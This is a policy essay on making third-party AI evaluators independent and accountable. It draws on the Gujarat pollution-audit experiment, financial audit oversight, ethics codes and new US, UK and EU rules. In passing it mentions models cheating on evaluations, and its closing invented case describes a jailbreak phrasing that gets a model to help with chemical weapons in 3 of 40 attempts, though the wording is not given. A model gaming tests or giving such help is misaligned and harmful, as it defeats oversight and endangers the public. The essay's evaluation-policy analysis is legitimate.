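From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

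Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
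- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

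The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of those plants and found that the ordinary audits were unreliable. Ordinary auditors had reported that 93 per cent of the plants met the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, where the regulator was unlikely to take an interest.

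Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were less likely to report compliance at the plants under the new rules, so the reduction was not due to better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

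Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. An honest audit therefore posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced all four as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with some checks. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when it began, which suggests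 accuracy pay helped. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that year may have caused the jump.

A parallel experiment in Gujarat tested more frequent inspections of the plants themselves. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the extra inspections improved compliance modestly and at a high cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. Better information from auditors seems to have been more useful than more visits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator required random assignment of auditors in 2015. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network. The audit experiment lasted only two years, though, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors and their checkers might eventually start to collude.

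### Inspecting financial auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges still choose and pay their own auditors, but since 2003 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the auditors' work. Congress set up the board, a private non-profit corporation, in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Its record therefore gives some idea of what inspection can do when clients still pay their auditors.

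The board is also supposed to inspect foreign auditors whose clients are listed in the United States, but some governments refuse to let it in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated reported earnings less. The study adjusted for common economic differences between the companies, but countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits.

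Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, followed audit firms over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm gave more clients a failing opinion. Some of these extra failing opinions went to clients whose accounts were wrong at the time, and so were deserved. This is good evidence that the inspectors' criticism changed auditors' judgements and did not just make them nervous enough to warn about every client.

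The international evidence is less clear. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2025) used 20 years of data to compare audits before and after countries set up oversight boards. It found some improvement, but the result depended on the measure of audit quality and the research design, so setting up a board evidently does not guarantee better audits everywhere.

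Inspectors are more positive. Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 of them in 20 countries, and a large majority believed auditors often changed their procedures in response to feedback. They thought auditors wanted to avoid enforcement and criticism in published reports. People tend to think well of their own work, so the survey is better evidence of why inspection might succeed than of how often it does. Some inspectors also thought auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about quality, which is hard to fix while clients choose the auditor.

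Inspection may also make readers trust reports more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that American investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after public oversight of auditors began. Greater trust is useful if the audits have improved, but an inspector who only appears strict could also produce it.

A code is still useful in such a system because inspectors need written standards to judge the work against. A rule that has little effect on a programmer reading it alone may have more effect on an auditor who expects an inspector to ask about it.

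### What AI evaluation could copy

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors were paid from a central pool instead of by the plants they audited. METR and Transluce already take no fee from the AI developers they evaluate, and depend on them mainly for access. For these evaluators, the most useful part of the experiment may therefore be that plants could not choose or dismiss their auditors. If a developer had to admit an evaluator chosen by someone else, it could not replace that evaluator after a bad report.

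Assigning evaluators to developers at random would be difficult. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms covered hundreds of plants, but only a few companies build frontier models, and the four outside organisations in OpenAI's November pilot had different specialities. A lottery might assign experts on deception to a biology test. Conflicts of interest would rule out more evaluators, so the same evaluator and developer would soon be paired again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend time learning about a client, as in finance. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer trains its models. A neutral body could appoint a suitable evaluator for a fixed term of several years, and the developer would have no right to end the appointment early.

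There are also too few AI developers for researchers to repeat the experiment by putting half of them under new rules, so any reform of AI evaluation will have to rely more on argument and on experience in other fields.

Repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, and could compare the results with a legal limit. Two competent AI evaluators may get very different results because they use different software or count cheating differently. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending only on how cheating was counted. A second round of expert red-teaming can also take weeks, and the developer may change the model in that time.

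Parts of an evaluation are inexpensive to repeat, however. A second team could rerun a random sample of automated tasks, recalculate the scores and check some of the transcripts for cheating the first team missed. As in Gujarat, the first team should not know in advance which parts the second will check. This would catch invented or careless results, but not a test with the wrong questions. The second team would also have to be independent of the first. That is harder in a small field than it was in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges never competed for the same audits.

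Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be a mistake for now. It worked in Gujarat because a repeat reading was a reasonable approximation of the truth. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to report whatever they expected that team to find, and an evaluator who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed would earn less.

Better reports would also need to be backed by consequences. The plants slightly over the limit did not clean up even when auditors reported on them truthfully, and a developer could likewise read an accurate, alarming evaluation and release the model anyway.

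### A common fund for AI assessments

The proposal closest to Gujarat's central pool is the AI Assessment Fund, which Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie outlined in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. The leading AI companies would provide most of the money, and philanthropists could add to it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that a company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company at the time. They say large American companies pay a similar amount for a financial audit.

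The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no developer could reward a lenient one with another contract. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum qualifications, approve evaluation methods and rotate assessors who had worked with a single company for a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

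The plan deals well with an evaluator's dependence on one paying client, but less well with dependence on the industry. All the main contributors would be developers, and they might share an interest in assessors who don't delay releases. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. That would get the fund started quickly, but let the companies under test help shape the rules before any independent board could object.

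Formal control over hiring may not be enough either. American law gives a committee of a listed company's board the power to hire its auditor, to keep the auditor independent of the managers. Yet 21 experienced partners at the four largest accounting firms told researchers that managers often still had the most influence over the choice, according to a summary from the American Accounting Association. An AI fund that asked developers which evaluators they would be comfortable admitting could likewise leave developers with the most influence.

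The plan calls for secure access and for checks such as having a second person review important decisions. It does not include surprise repeat measurements, which helped make the fixed fee work in Gujarat. It also bases contributions on capital spending, so a developer that rented most of its computers would pay much less than one that bought them, even if their models were equally dangerous. Basing contributions on total computing spending would be fairer.

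The largest weakness is that joining would be voluntary. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, although the regulator did not always enforce this. The PCAOB's funding is also compulsory, because it can charge fees to more than 8,400 public companies, according to the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB*, a critical account. An AI fund would have only a few large contributors, and if one left after an unwelcome report, the fund would lose access to that company's models and a good part of its budget.

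## Who could enforce a code for AI evaluators, and how?

An evaluator could leave a voluntary code after one unwelcome ruling, just as a developer could leave a voluntary assessment fund after one unwelcome report. Enforcing a code takes somebody who can judge a complaint and impose a penalty that the evaluator can't avoid by resigning. Professions that enforce their codes have a standard clear enough to judge conduct by, a way to complain, access to the evidence, an impartial panel, a penalty that matters and a right of appeal. AEF-1 gives AI evaluators a start on the standard, but they have very little of the rest.

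### How secrecy and small numbers get in the way

A standard becomes clearer as panels apply it and publish their decisions. Many disputes in AI evaluation would concern confidential findings, so panels would have to omit the important facts from their published decisions, and other evaluators would learn little from reading them. There are also few past cases, since embedded assessments began only in autumn 2026. A code should therefore start with rules that need little interpretation, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result.

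Teammates and the developer's staff are the people most likely to notice that an evaluator has softened a finding, but they have usually signed confidentiality agreements. They may also want to work with the same evaluator again, because the field has few employers. Since 2011, a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission has forbidden anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities law violation to the commission. An evaluators' association can't impose such a rule on developers, but evaluators could ask for a clause in every access agreement that lets both sides' staff speak to the code's investigators, who would have the same duty of confidentiality.

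Investigators need evidence. Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has a legal power to demand documents. A voluntary association can only ask its members for them, and an embedded evaluator's notes and logs may be on the developer's machines. The developer could then decide which complaints succeed by choosing which logs to hand over. To prevent this, an access agreement could require the developer to preserve a sealed copy of these records for several years. Investigators might read the copy in a secure digital environment. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such an environment for evaluations.

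An impartial panel is hard to find in such a small field. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, so a panel drawn from them would often judge a partner or a competitor for access to the same developer. People also change jobs quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic, another who now works for the state's emergency services office, and an adviser who is now at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a panel chosen from the same circle could keep losing members to the companies whose evaluators it judged. Retired judges, auditors and statisticians could fill most of the seats, with an evaluator from another specialty to explain the technical points.

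Expulsion matters only if developers, governments or funders require evaluators to be members, and a developer may not mind an evaluator who was expelled for leniency. Publishing a finding that someone broke the code is a better penalty for independent evaluators, because they depend on their reputations. The pollsters' association published such a finding against Gilbert Burnham, who was not a member.

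Secrecy can also hurt the accused. An evaluator who worded a finding cautiously because of information the developer won't release may be unable to mention that information in their own defence. A fair procedure would give the defence the same secure access as the investigators, require written reasons for the decision and have different people hear any appeal. This procedure would need still more of the few qualified people, but a wrong decision could end a career in a field with so few employers.

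### How accountants leave room for judgement

The Declaration treats rigid rules as unworkable for people whose duties conflict. Accountants' duties also conflict, yet accountants can be disciplined. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code that much of the world's accounting profession uses. The board does not punish anyone itself. National bodies adopt the code, often with changes, and deal with breaches. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, revised two of its standards in September 2026 to keep them in line with the international ethics code (Prickett, *FRC revises two auditing and assurance standards*, 2026).

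The IESBA's code rests on five broad principles: integrity, objectivity, competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour. The board could not list every situation in which an accountant might be tempted to break them, so it prescribes a procedure. An auditor must:

1. Identify anything that threatens compliance. The code names five kinds of threat: self-interest, reviewing one's own work, advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation.
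2. Evaluate the threat. The auditor asks whether a reasonable and informed outsider, weighing the same facts, would probably conclude that the auditor was still complying.
3. Deal with a threat that fails this test by removing its cause, applying a safeguard or refusing the work.
4. Record the threat, the safeguard and the reasoning.

An evaluator who used to share a flat with the head of the developer's safety team would face a familiarity threat. The evaluator might withdraw, or stay on the project while a colleague interviews the safety team and scores that part of the test. Two honest evaluators could choose differently, and both would comply if they had considered the facts and written down why their choice was adequate.

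The code also prohibits some conduct outright. For instance, an auditor may not own shares in an audit client or accept an audit fee that depends on the result. Deliberation doesn't excuse breaking these rules, because the IESBA considers no safeguard sufficient.

Most of the procedure concerns conflicts of interest, but the accountants' code also covers one conflict of obligations that AI evaluators will recognise. Since 2017, the IESBA's code has allowed accountants who find a client breaking the law to report it to an appropriate authority without breaching their duty of confidentiality to the client. They must weigh matters such as how serious the harm could be and whether the authority can act. An evaluators' code could similarly require evaluators to record briefly which duties clash, who could suffer, what they considered doing and whom they consulted.

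### What a panel could punish

A panel that reads such a record does not have to decide what it would have done in the evaluator's place. It could find a breach if the evaluator:

- made no assessment, or wrote one only after seeing the results;
- left out an important fact that they knew;
- promised a safeguard and did not apply it;
- reached a conclusion that no reasonable evaluator could defend.

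The last of these requires the panel to judge substance, which is awkward in a field whose methods are unsettled. English courts faced the same problem with doctors, who often disagree about treatment. Since the *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor has generally not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported the treatment, even if other doctors opposed it. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis.

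This test would suit AI evaluation. Competent people disagree about whether to count a model's cheating as a failure or discard the affected attempts, so a panel should accept either method. It should not accept an evaluator trying both and reporting only the result that was better for the developer, because no responsible body of opinion supports that.

A code can let practitioners choose between conflicting duties and still be enforceable if it requires them to decide before the work starts, write down their reasons and let somebody else read them. The 1985 Declaration required no such record. Adding that requirement would keep most of what the ISI wanted, because the evaluator would still make the choice.

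The IESBA's code is more lenient on one point: missing records do not by themselves determine whether a firm considered a matter or was independent. A large audit firm has other files and witnesses that can show what it did. An embedded evaluator may have left all other evidence on the developer's laptop, so an evaluators' code should treat a missing assessment as a breach in itself.

Records have drawbacks. Evaluators may write defensively because lawyers may later want to read a note such as "I considered warning the public." A dishonest evaluator can also invent respectable reasons for a decision made to please a friend.

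### Where this failed in financial auditing

Senior partners at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron, the energy company, as an audit client. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for non-audit work. According to an email summarising the meeting, the partners thought the fees could reach $100 million a year. They decided that the nature of the services mattered more than the size of the fees, and that Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk. Enron went bankrupt that December, after years of misleading accounts.

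The partners worked under American rules, not the IESBA's code, but they did roughly what the code prescribes. They identified a threat, evaluated it and left a record. A panel that checked only whether an assessment existed would have been satisfied. The problem was that the partners were judging their own objectivity about an enormous client they stood to lose.

Auditors have also faked their records. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, a British tribunal found that staff at its auditor, KPMG, had given the regulator's inspectors false documents, including meeting minutes written after the inspection began. KPMG was fined £14.4 million in 2022. Evaluators could prevent this kind of fraud with little effort if, before testing starts, they lodged a sealed, dated copy of each assessment with the body that runs the code. For serious threats, someone from another organisation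 should also have to approve the assessment.

Sometimes a fixed rule is better than leaving the decision to a professional's judgement. In 2021 the IESBA banned auditors of listed companies and similar clients from selling them any other service that might lead the auditors to review their own work. Until then, auditors could often provide such services if they applied safeguards. If one such client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for five years in a row, the board also normally requires the firm to give up the audit.

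A code for AI evaluators can't simply copy the accountants' numbers, such as the limit on fees. An evaluator funded entirely by fees from six developers would get at least a sixth of its income, or about 17 per cent, from one of them. With so few possible clients, any organisation that depends on developers' fees would probably break the rule, which is a good argument for funding evaluators some other way.

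### Six routes to enforcement

The ways of enforcing a code differ mainly in whether they bind the individual evaluator, the organisation or only the developer.

| Route | Whom it binds | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional register | People who choose to join | The body that runs it | Removal, with publicity |
| Contract or grant terms | Those who sign | A court, an arbitrator or the funder | Damages, lost access or lost funding |
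| Accreditation | Evaluation organisations | An accreditation body | Suspension or loss of accreditation |
| Legal duties on developers | Developers | A regulator or attorney general | Fines |
| Legal duties on auditors | Auditors of compliance with the law | A state agency | Loss of the right to do that work |
| Whistleblower law | Employers, and sometimes their clients | Usually a court | Compensation or an order to stop |

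### Britain's planned register

In June 2026 the UK government launched a consortium to build a profession of "AI assurance" (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other founding members include the national accreditation service, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy. In its first year the consortium is due to produce a voluntary, government-backed code of ethics, a description of the skills practitioners need, and a list of the information they need from the companies they examine. BCS calls a professional register a "likely mechanism" for showing that someone follows the code.

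No draft of the code seems to have appeared by early December. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* that in September BCS's deputy president again called for the AI industry to "professionalise", but that call doesn't settle who would hear complaints or what the penalties would be. Political support is also uncertain. The plan came from Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office, and its successor could let the plan lapse.

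In its roadmap, the UK government says it also considered certifying evaluation processes and accrediting firms, but started with people because it thought the market was too immature for either alternative to reach its potential. Certification can be slow and expensive, and certifying a method might imply that experts agree on it when they don't. The government also thought it might be too early to create a regulated industry body. This is sensible, but it means the first version of the code will apply only to people who choose to adopt it.

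One advantage of the register over a club of frontier evaluators is its potential size. The roadmap put the UK's AI assurance workforce at about 12,500, and most of them presumably examine ordinary business systems. A body with even a few thousand members could afford investigators and find panellists who have never needed access to OpenAI. Those panellists would need expert help to judge a complaint about evaluation awareness, but they could easily judge one about an undisclosed payment.

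However, frontier evaluators have little reason to join. None of the founding organisations BCS lists specialises in testing frontier models, and METR can work at Anthropic without registering. The UK government could give evaluators a reason by requiring any outside contractor who tests models for the AI Security Institute to register.

### Contracts and grants

Unlike a professional association, a contract can bind the developer. An access agreement could require both sides to follow the code, preserve the records and accept an independent arbitrator's decision. The evaluator would then have a remedy if the developer blocked an unwelcome conclusion, and the developer would have one if the evaluator leaked a trade secret.

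But the people who rely on an evaluation are usually not parties to the contract. If the evaluator and the developer are both happy with a misleadingly gentle report, neither will complain. The contract could give a third party, such as the body that runs the code, the right to enforce certain clauses, which English law has allowed since 1999. However, the developer would have to agree, and might prefer an evaluator who did not ask for this.

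A foundation could enforce the code through grant conditions, which don't need the developer's consent. It could fund only evaluators who follow the code and stop funding any whom a panel found in breach. This would matter a great deal to a non-profit such as METR, which is funded mostly by donations. It would also give more power to donors who may own stakes in AI companies, so the funder should act on the panel's findings rather than make its own.

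Insurers could apply similar pressure. Fathom, an organisation that sponsored one of California's new laws, published *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, in which evaluators complain that nobody knows who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, wants insurance designed for the profession. An insurer that expected to pay for careless evaluations would have reason to ask for the threat assessments and charge more if there were none.

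### Accrediting the organisation

Brown would set up accreditation first, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". An accreditation body inspects an organisation's staff, procedures and safeguards, and can suspend or withdraw its approval. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, also quoted by Fathom, argues that evaluators paid by clients need someone above them to check that they follow the rules.

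Accreditors already have experience assessing independence. The main international standard for testing laboratories requires a laboratory to keep identifying risks to its impartiality and to show how it removes or reduces them, and inspectors ask to see the evidence. This procedure is close to the one accountants use.

Accreditation deals well with organisational faults, such as dependence on one funder or a habit of letting developers edit conclusions. It can't remove a dishonest evaluator from the field, since they can move to another laboratory. It works best when inspectors can compare a laboratory's methods with an agreed standard. For a chemical test, they can send several laboratories the same sample. A similar check in AI evaluation would work mainly for automated tests.

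### Laws that bind the developer

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the developers that signed it use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they commit to having independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. These evaluators need relevant expertise, adequate information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

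A developer must bring in outsiders unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable, but in such a small field a developer might use it often. The Commission's fines also give it no direct power over evaluators. If an evaluator writes a dishonest report, the Commission can reject the report and take action against the developer, but it can't strike the evaluator off.

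Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits from 2028. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of revenue, and the publicity would probably do more harm. The audits check compliance with the law, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York had required them.

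### California's rules for auditors

California took the opposite approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set rules for auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). One of them, AB 1405, comes closer than anything else to an enforceable code for individual evaluators.

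By January 2029 a state agency must set up a public register of AI auditors with a way for anyone to report misconduct. From then on, unregistered people may not carry out a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains several rules that match the problems evaluators have already had:

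- An auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit.
- A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for that company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Auditors may not assess their own work.
- They must keep the evidence behind their results for at least 10 years.
- Their reports must describe any material gaps in the access or evidence they had.

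The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during an assessment would have broken the first rule if the assessment had been a covered audit. The legislature had considered an earlier version that would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit.

The agency may investigate complaints, remove violators from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Before removing anyone, it must explain why in writing and give them a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 therefore provides most of what is needed for enforcement: rules, a complaints channel, evidence, a decision-maker, a penalty and at least a basic form of appeal.

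The law treats licensed accountants differently. They can satisfy its independence rules by following the professional standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints. The institute's code also uses threats and safeguards. The legislature has thus accepted a professional code based partly on judgement as equivalent to its own rules, but only for a profession that already has licences, inspections and a disciplinary board.

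The law's main limitation is its scope. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish would probably have to register. An evaluator who measures how well a model can hack, or whether it deceives its users, probably would not, unless the test was part of such an audit. The auditor also gives the report to the audited company, and there is no general duty to publish it, so the public might never see an honest report with alarming findings.

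The other law, SB 813, lets the same agency designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must develop procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. The companies being assessed may pay these organisations market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. A developer sued over harm caused by its model can point to an audit done to a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case. That gives developers some reason to hire a designated organisation, and perhaps to prefer a lenient one.

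The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws. It argued that California would fragment regulation by creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The industry's worry is reasonable for companies that operate in many states. A register also costs money. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If only a few dozen firms registered, fees would have to be high to cover that.

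A California bill, AB 1, would address developers' power to choose their own evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Legislators may still change the bill a great deal or reject it.

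### Evaluators who report wrongdoing

Discipline protects the public from bad evaluators, but evaluators who speak out also need protection from retaliation. The law still leaves a gap in that protection for people who work inside a developer without being its employees.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. An earlier draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law does not. Illinois's law protects employees who raise safety concerns and gives them confidential ways to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

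AB 1405 instead bars registered auditors from retaliating against their own staff for reporting that the auditor has broken the auditing rules. So a METR employee at Anthropic who discovered that Anthropic was hiding a danger might not be protected by either California law, because Anthropic is not their employer and the complaint would not be about METR.

American law has closed a similar gap before. After Enron, Congress protected people who reported fraud at listed companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this protection also covered employees of a listed company's private contractors. The majority noted Congress's concern about outside professionals such as Enron's accountants, who had faced retaliation for trying to report misconduct. Legislators could write the same protection into AI law without waiting for a court.

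European law is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, subcontractors and people who work under their supervision, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It would probably protect most outside evaluators who reported such a breach through the proper channels. But the directive protects reports about breaches of law, so it may not protect an evaluator who reports that a model is dangerous when no law has been broken.

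A code for evaluators can require them to refuse access agreements that forbid reports to a regulator, and it can state that a member who makes such a report in good faith commits no professional offence. It can't cancel a confidentiality agreement or stop a lawsuit, but it can set up a legal fund of the kind Andreas Georgiou needed in Greece.

### The case for reforming institutions first

Many people who know the field well would focus less on individual ethics. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent auditors with deep access to developers' confidential information. The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although they do not all endorse every claim.

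Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can't judge most of the evidence about a model's safety, because important details are legitimately secret and even published ones take expertise to interpret. The public therefore needs to trust the auditor, and that trust should come from arrangements that outsiders can check. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They would also use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move in either direction between auditors and developers. They also want to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

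Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge the developer as a whole, because a safe model can still do harm if the company guards it badly. They also propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much an audit can establish. These range from the first, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the fourth, where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two are not yet feasible.

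An "auditor of auditors" would supervise AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be a non-profit modelled on the board that inspects American financial auditors, and the government would have to approve its standards. Insurers and government buyers could also give developers reasons to accept audits.

The evidence strongly supports this view. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them, which didn't require improving the auditors' character. An evaluator with excellent values still can't test a model the developer won't share, publish a paragraph the developer has removed, or force a company to read the report. A code that holds individuals responsible for such problems could even do harm, because a developer could cite its evaluators' principles instead of giving them better terms.

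But institutions depend on individual conduct too. In 2019 KPMG's American firm paid $50 million to settle charges that it had used stolen information about which of its audits the oversight board planned to inspect. Some of the people involved had moved to KPMG from the board, and one still worked at the board. The board had inspectors, legal powers and penalties, but its system still relied on individuals to keep its inspection plans secret. A waiting period before board staff could join an audit firm might have helped, but it would not have applied to the person who still worked at the board.

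An auditor of auditors would also need something to enforce. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and adjust the scope of their work as problems emerge. Somebody would have to decide whether an auditor had used that freedom honestly, and the obvious way to do so would be to inspect a record of threats, safeguards and reasons. The American board can bar an individual accountant from auditing listed companies as well as fine a firm, so a public system can discipline both individuals and firms.

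The timing favours doing both, because Illinois's audits start in 2028 and California's register in 2029, but evaluators are already working inside OpenAI and Anthropic. If funders and access agreements required these evaluators to file dated assessments now, a future panel could draw on real cases instead of guessing what a reasonable evaluator does.

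## How would a code decide a hard case?

In an invented case, an independent evaluator is testing a developer's new model, which is due for release in ten days. A red-teamer on the evaluator's staff has found a way of phrasing requests that sometimes gets past the safeguards. In 3 of the team's 40 attempts, the model helps with making a chemical weapon, and an outside chemist judges that help correct and dangerous. The same attack failed all 40 times on the developer's previous model.

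The developer wants the report to say the evaluator found "no significant evidence" of dangerous help, and to be published after the release. The foundation that funds the evaluator wants press coverage. A government institute has asked for early notice of findings like this one. Anyone who learned the wording of the attack could repeat it. The access agreement gives the evaluator the final say over the text and lets the developer remove confidential information, but it doesn't mention the publication date or the government.

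### What 3 runs out of 40 show

The observed rate is *p* = 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could be quite different. The simplest textbook formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range that starts below zero, which is impossible for a rate. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With *n* = 40 runs and *z* = 1.96, the value for 95 per cent confidence:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.0750 + 0.0480) / 1.0960 = 0.1122

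half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) = 1.7883 × 0.0483 = 0.0864

The interval is 0.1122 ± 0.0864, or about 2.6 to 19.9 per cent. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the attack has the same chance of working each time.

ISED advises evaluators to specify the contexts to which a result applies. Here, 7.5 per cent is the success rate of a single attack by someone trying to get past the safeguards, not the share of ordinary chemistry questions that get a dangerous answer. An attacker who makes ten attempts at that rate has about a 54 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 2.6 per cent, the chance is about 23 per cent.

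The developer's sentence has some technical basis. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, can compare the new model's 3 safeguard failures with the old model's none. If the two models were equally vulnerable and there were three failures in all, all three would occur in the same model about 24 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5 per cent, which here would have required the new model's safeguards to fail 6 times in 40. The developer could truthfully say that the test found no statistically significant increase over the previous model.

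One run is enough to show that someone can get dangerous help from the new model, provided the chemist is right. The interval only shows how uncertain the evaluator is about how often this happens. Most people who read "no significant evidence" would think the model had passed.

### The case under the Declaration

The developer's sentence is the easiest part to decide, and the evaluator should refuse to sign. The International Statistical Institute's *ISI Declaration on Professional Ethics* (1985) states in clause 1.3 that statisticians should not misrepresent findings "by commission or omission", and the developer's sentence omits three failures. The Declaration's commentary also asks statisticians to resist forms of publication that are likely to mislead, even implicitly.

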